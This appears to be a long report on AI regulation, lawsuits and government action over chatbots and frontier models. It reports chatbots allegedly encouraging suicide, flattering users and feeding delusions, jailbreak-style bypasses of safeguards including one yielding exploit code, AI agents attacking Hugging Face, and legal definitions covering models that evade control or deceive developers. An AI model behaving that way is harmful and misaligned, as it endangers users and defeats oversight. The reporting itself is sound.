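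OpenAI told the Garante that it corrects false statements about people where it can. If that fails, it tries to filter the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers, though the model may still contain it. The European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that regulators could order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model, but neither the Garante nor the DPC has ordered OpenAI or Meta to do so. The Garante did not ask for erasure even after finding that OpenAI could not show a legal basis for its training.

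The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also did not set a binding limit on what Meta could train on later. It negotiated the changes and has to keep monitoring them. *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), from its next case, stresses that the DPC has "not approved, or found compliant" the professional networking company's training.

Still, the LinkedIn case suggests the approach spread. LinkedIn told the DPC about its plans in March 2025, eight months before it meant to start. It then agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, and to do more to exclude data from users under 18.

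X, formerly Twitter, was less cooperative. It had already begun training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts when the DPC went to the Irish High Court in August 2024. X agreed to permanently stop using the posts, but the promise covered only those it had processed between May and August that year. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a new inquiry into X's use of European data for training.

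### The companies' case against delay

Meta called the 2024 pause a "step backwards for European innovation", according to Silicon Republic. It argued that its models needed European posts to understand local languages and culture, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. Meta also said the pause prevented it from launching its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Pauses European GenAI Development Over Privacy Concerns*. The delay led to better notices and forms for Europeans, though the posts they covered were already public.

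The complaint about delay is reasonable. Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead in the UK, three months after the pause. In the EU, regulators took six months just to agree on a common position. For most of that time, Meta could not know what it would have to change.

The link to Meta AI is less convincing. Meta launched the assistant in the EU in spring 2025, before it began training on European posts, so it evidently did not need them to offer the product. The posts may have improved later versions, but the company could have launched an earlier version during the pause.

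Italy's order had a more immediate downside, because people lost a tool they were already using. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. The use of tools for getting around such blocks also rose, which may help explain the recovery.

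The privacy gains are harder to measure, because they depend on how many people used the forms and whether the filters worked. People who objected before 27 May 2025 kept their posts out of a model from which Meta could not easily have removed them later. Those who missed the notice got much less protection, because Meta treated silence as permission, and both the DPC and the Cologne court allowed it to.

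## Deaths linked to chatbots and the protection of users

Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI start checking users' ages in 2023, but OpenAI used stricter checks through Yoti only in Italy. In the United States, young users got most of their protections later, after parents had sued developers over their children's deaths. Attorneys general, federal officials and legislators soon also put pressure on developers.

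### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. On 22 October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a chatbot allegedly used sexually suggestive language with the boy and asked if "he had a plan" for suicide.

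Character Technologies announced new safeguards within a day of the *Garcia* lawsuit, including a pop-up with a suicide hotline and a reminder after an hour of use. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for users under 18. It could hardly have built that model in a few days, but it may have started work on it because of *Garcia*.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also treated the app as a product in claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not in claims about the ideas expressed in a conversation. In July she refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason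 University (2026).

By October 2025 families had filed six suits over Character.AI. On 28 October two US senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The next day the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit those chats to two hours a day until then. It gave news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. The company had a motive not to credit the families' lawsuits, which had produced much of the news coverage and probably prompted many of the regulators' questions.

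In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death, and Conway's ruling does not bind other judges. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies the same week as the settlement.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages but no one had stepped in. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards.

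On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. It admitted that its protections could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and launched them on 29 September. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off some features. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress in the teenager. The teenager has to agree to the link and can later remove it, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

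On 16 September, hours before Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate committee, OpenAI announced that it would also estimate users' ages. The system, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, uses account details and patterns of use to estimate whether someone is under 18. When the result is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings, which adults can remove by proving their age with a selfie or identity document.

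Public officials were pressing OpenAI at the same time. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring plan. Later that month, California's Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman and by what the company had done since the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

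### What the families have to prove

The Raines' claims are typical. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they include strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition.

Under California's strict liability rules, a design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The families criticise features such as the way ChatGPT flatters users, imitates human feeling and continues conversations about suicide.

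A failure-to-warn claim concerns a danger that the company knew or should have known about and that users would not recognise. OpenAI's statement that its protections weakened in long conversations could help the families, since few parents would have guessed this.

Plaintiffs in later suits allege that OpenAI was negligent in releasing GPT-4o, the model most of them had used, too early and despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025).

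The families can claim strict liability for a defective product only if ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI argues that it is a service. The law review comment *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service. Conway's ruling helps the families, but a California judge could choose not to follow it. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still pursue negligence claims.

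The families must also prove causation under either theory, which may be harder. Suicide usually has several causes, so OpenAI can point to illness, trouble at home or earlier attempts. Chat logs give the families unusually detailed evidence of what the person read and wrote before dying, but not of what would have happened without ChatGPT.

### The coordinated cases in California

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the California cases for pretrial work. He paused them until a trial judge took over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13.

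Coordinating the cases lets the families share the documents and testimony from discovery, instead of each paying to find out what OpenAI knew. It also ties each family to a larger and slower proceeding. One plaintiffs' lawyer objected to the arrangement.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases, some of which also name Microsoft as a defendant. At a July 2026 hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

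By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). More than 15 months after the Raines sued, the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product.

### The FTC's questions and California's law

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The agency asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, test for harm before and after launch, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots.

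Because the FTC was studying the whole industry, it could question companies that no family had sued, and families did not have to pay for the inquiry. But the orders required only information, so a company could comply fully without changing its product.

California went further with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers "companion chatbots", which are systems that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes customer-service bots and some video-game characters. OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT fits the definition because it is a general assistant, although many people use it for company.

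An operator must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals.

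SB 243 also lets an injured user sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This makes small cases more worthwhile, and the plaintiff doesn't have to argue over whether software is a product.

Two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, Character Technologies announced stricter limits than the law requires. Minors in California can still legally have open-ended conversations with a companion chatbot, as long as the operator provides the reminders and other safeguards.

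### The Meta settlement

Attorneys general had meanwhile spent years pursuing Meta over Facebook and Instagram. They accused it of designing features that encouraged children to overuse the apps, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to resolve the claims before trial. Four states went to trial on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later.

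Reports of the settlement's size range from $16.8 billion to $18 billion, mainly because some include Texas. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a main agreement worth up to $17.1 billion and a separate Texas deal worth more than $1 billion. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) also gives $17.1 billion for the main agreement, a figure that California's attorney general rounded to $17 billion. The lowest figure comes from FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, which took "over $16.8 billion" from the court papers.

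Meta does not have to pay all of this. Part of the money depends on whether its competitors accept similar limits:

| | Guaranteed | Depends on competitors | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | about $12 billion | about $5 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Main agreement and Texas | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18 billion |

The guaranteed $12.7 billion, which Meta will pay over ten years, is therefore the better measure of what the case has cost it so far. According to Fortune (2026), the states' lawyers had suggested that about $200 billion was a realistic target at trial. The guaranteed settlement is about 6% of that amount.

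Teenagers will generally be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also limit notifications, hide like counts by default and offer a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts. Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy. Most of these duties last ten years. Rogers approved the agreement within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

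An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and data will report to a committee of attorneys general. The public will get summaries but probably not the underlying data. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta must plan how to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's own recommendations are not binding. Only the governments involved can enforce the settlement, and families and schools can continue their own suits.

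The part of Meta's settlement that depends on competitors could lead them to adopt similar terms. If companies such as TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits and comparable payments, Meta must pay more and tighten its own limits on time and night-time use, but its rivals lose the advantage of looser rules. Hours after the settlement became public, Meta urged both companies to adopt the same measures.

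Critics doubted the limits would be enough. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the deal leaves infinite scroll in place. But she thought the deal put AI developers "on notice" that they would not get five to seven years to work out how to treat children.

### Florida and eight other states sue OpenAI

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, the first state to do so. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while suppressing internal warnings, and of collecting children's data without meaningful parental oversight. Florida seeks damages and an end to these practices.

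On 14 October, seven weeks after the Meta settlement, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, which the states had coordinated and prepared with the same lawyers.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it knew of serious dangers, including bad medical advice and the encouragement of suicide and delusions. They cite ChatGPT's app-store age rating of 12+ or 13+ as one of these reassurances. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Both accusations closely resemble the claims against Meta. The complaints also cover OpenAI's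 autonomous agents.

A deception claim avoids some of the difficulties the families face. A state generally has to prove only that OpenAI misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death or counts as a product. But OpenAI could respond to the claim partly by changing what it tells parents, without making the chatbot any safer.

*OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Like Meta, it has called for industry-wide measures.

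### When a user threatens other people

Some of the cases concern people who hurt someone else. In such cases, OpenAI may have to decide whether to report a private conversation to the police.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had discussed alerting the police but decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. The Wall Street Journal revealed this ten days after the shooting.

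Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa for a meeting on 24 February and said afterwards that they had offered no substantial new safety measures. Two days later OpenAI told him that it had relaxed its test for contacting the police. It could now refer a user who seemed likely to commit violence soon, even if the user had not named all of a target, a method and a time. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. OpenAI said that it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under the new test.

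Solomon had not ordered any of this, and OpenAI announced it before any victim's family had sued. Canadian ministers and the press therefore deserve most of the credit. In March the family of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia, arguing that the company knew of the danger and warned no one. The province has also sued.

OpenAI takes a narrower view of its duties in court. A woman has sued it in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died and several others were injured. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. State prosecutors in Florida have opened a separate criminal investigation after reading his chats. The claim that OpenAI could not have known would be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, because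 its staff had reviewed the attacker's account months before the attack.

In April 2026 a Californian woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. She alleged that OpenAI had deactivated his account the previous year, then restored it a day later after a staff member called the ban a mistake. The account held a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Within about a week of her suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account again, so the order only prevented the company from restoring it before the hearing.

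Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to stop one suit over the deaths because a similar one was under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports, so OpenAI has to defend both suits.

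A looser test for calling the police also produces more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. If reviewers report 90% of them and one in every 100,000 other users, the police get 900 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Officers would question more than ten innocent people for each dangerous one, and some users in distress might stop confiding in the chatbot or anyone else.

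### Which pressure came before which change

The table sets the main product changes beside the legal and political events of the same period.

| Date | Suits, inquiries and laws | Changes by developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI adds hotline pop-ups and time reminders |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for minors |
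| May 2025 | Judge lets *Garcia* proceed | |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies; Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI lists planned safeguards |
| September 2025 | California and Delaware write to OpenAI; FTC questions seven companies; Senate hearing | OpenAI launches parental controls and announces age estimation |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; senators propose a ban for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for minors |
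| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's limits take effect |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; *Garcia* settles; court coordinates the OpenAI cases | OpenAI begins estimating ages |
| February 2026 | Canadian minister summons OpenAI | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT and relaxes its test for alerting police |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with the states | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
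| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

The *Raine* lawsuit is the most likely trigger for OpenAI's parental controls. OpenAI promised them a week after the suit, before the letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware and the FTC's orders. It had probably started work on them earlier, since a week is very little time to design such a feature, but the lawsuit gave it a reason to commit to a date. Age estimation is harder to attribute to any one source of pressure, because by mid-September OpenAI also faced the FTC, the two attorneys general and a Senate hearing.

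OpenAI may plausibly have retired GPT-4o for commercial reasons. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The model was also at the centre of the lawsuits, so OpenAI had little reason to keep it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sex, when it faced about two dozen private suits and one from Florida. The eight states sued two months later, so their suits cannot have caused the launch, although OpenAI may have expected more states to follow Florida.

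Meta made similar changes to its AI characters without losing a case about them. It announced parental controls in October 2025 and suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026. It had received the FTC's orders and faced separate suits over social media, so fear of liability was probably one reason for its changes too.

### Whether the protections work

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Using a test and a passing standard that it chose itself, OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

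The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against harmful content online, got a worse result the same month when it sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to two OpenAI models. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had used the version for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and had missed its latest update. The test is therefore better evidence of how the model behaves than of what a teenager using the app would have seen.

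Parental controls help only if a parent sets them up and the child keeps using the linked account. A Washington Post columnist got around them in minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Age estimation can cover children whose parents do nothing, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Those minors would get the adult version.

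One of the newest lawsuits concerns a death that occurred after both protections were in place. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations, and neither ended them nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father said the family had not been worried about ChatGPT. Parents who aren't worried have little reason to link accounts, and without linked accounts they would not receive an alert. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for the death. OpenAI can still contest that claim in court.

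ChatGPT for Teens came out four months later. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, tested it and found that some of the protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). When states sued OpenAI the following week, the company said it would continue to improve its protections for children. The states argue that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous, though their examples may all date from before August.

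## Rules on testing and reporting the most capable models

Most of the protections for teenagers came after families sued over deaths. California, New York and the EU have also adopted rules meant to prevent much larger disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped design. These rules mostly require developers to test their models, explain their safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 the US government went further and intervened in the release of particular models, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose.

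### California's SB 53

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and 3 × 10²⁵ more to fine-tune would count. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

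A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, and whether outsiders check its work. It must also cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the risks from models the company uses only internally. The law lets each company set its own danger thresholds and decide which precautions are enough, but a company that breaks its own framework violates state law.

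When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and describe any part that outside evaluators played. It can black out trade secrets and security details. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services nonpublic summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

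A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
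- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law then defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

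A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition leaves out some alarming events. A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been harmed yet. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may not count either, unless it injures someone, causes catastrophic damage or deceives its own developer. Such a break-in happened in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

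A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine is 300 times as high.

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. These provisions may be among the law's more useful ones, because a state office with few AI specialists is unlikely to notice on its own that a company has broken its framework.

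### The EU's safety duties and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the company's revenue. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay.

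The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice turns these general duties into specific steps. Signatories examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explain their decision in a report to the AI Office. They normally have to use independent evaluators too. All the large developers that signed the code, including xAI, accepted this chapter, but Meta did not sign.

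The code is also stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a security breach even if nobody gets hurt.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, as well as fine its provider. It generally has to let the provider respond first, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

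New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. New York will still give developers less time to report an incident than California does, and can fine repeat offenders more. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

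| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
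| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

### What developers were already doing

Much of this was already normal practice. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Several also released safety reports, often called system cards or model cards, with their new models.

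But a company could skip a report or publish it late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report, then published one in August.

Developers began reporting more promptly at about the time the rules arrived. xAI published its report on Grok 4 within weeks of signing the EU code's safety chapter. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, three months after the EU duties began, and published a model card and a separate safety report the same month. The rules are a plausible reason for both, but the two companies had also faced heavy public criticism for earlier delays, including a letter to Google from British politicians.

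SB 53's effect is easier to see in the framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic wrote it specifically to comply with the law and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one. This separation makes sense for a company that can now be penalized for breaking its framework. It also means a developer could put only the promises that are easiest to keep in the binding document and leave the ambitious ones in a policy that the state cannot enforce.

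The first prominent complaint under SB 53 was about this kind of promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required models at that level to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

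Before 2026, that dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word. SB 53 made it a legal question, but the answer depends on how OpenAI worded its own framework. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the new duty to report incidents because the reports are confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Regulators have also missed deadlines. The EU's code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

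### The Commerce Department takes two models offline

US federal officials moved much faster than the states or the EU. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers whose models pass a threshold set by the National Security Agency. These developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using this part to create a mandatory licence.

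A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

Anthropic received an order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Politico had reported that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive resisted, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government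 standoff* (2026).

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones and two from OpenAI, and all of them could do it. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check, whereas the order gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern.

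Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

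The order clearly caused the shutdown and very likely led to the new classifier. It probably had less to do with the promises, since Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

### The legal basis for the order

Commerce relied on export-control law, which normally stops companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when the risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service is unacceptable.

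Both were hard to justify. Earlier proposals had covered a model's weights, which a buyer could take away and run, but Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. Commerce had said in published advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think it already had that power. The order also applied to foreigners from every country, while the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries such as China and Russia. However, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern.

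Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the lawsuit did not settle these questions. Commerce could use the same theory again, and other companies that sell AI over the internet do not know whether they need a licence to serve foreign customers or employ foreign engineers.

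### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to a US developer before a release. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to only about 20 government-approved companies. It had expected that it might need to release the model in stages, but not with a limit this strict, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

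OpenAI complied but publicly objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His description is too vague to establish whether the delay made the model safer.

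No law or order required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models, so the company had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

### A licence in all but name

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to "de facto licensing", in which a developer needs the government's permission in practice even though no statute requires it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August 2026, he argued that the government was setting the standards, choosing who got early access and deciding when the public could use a model.

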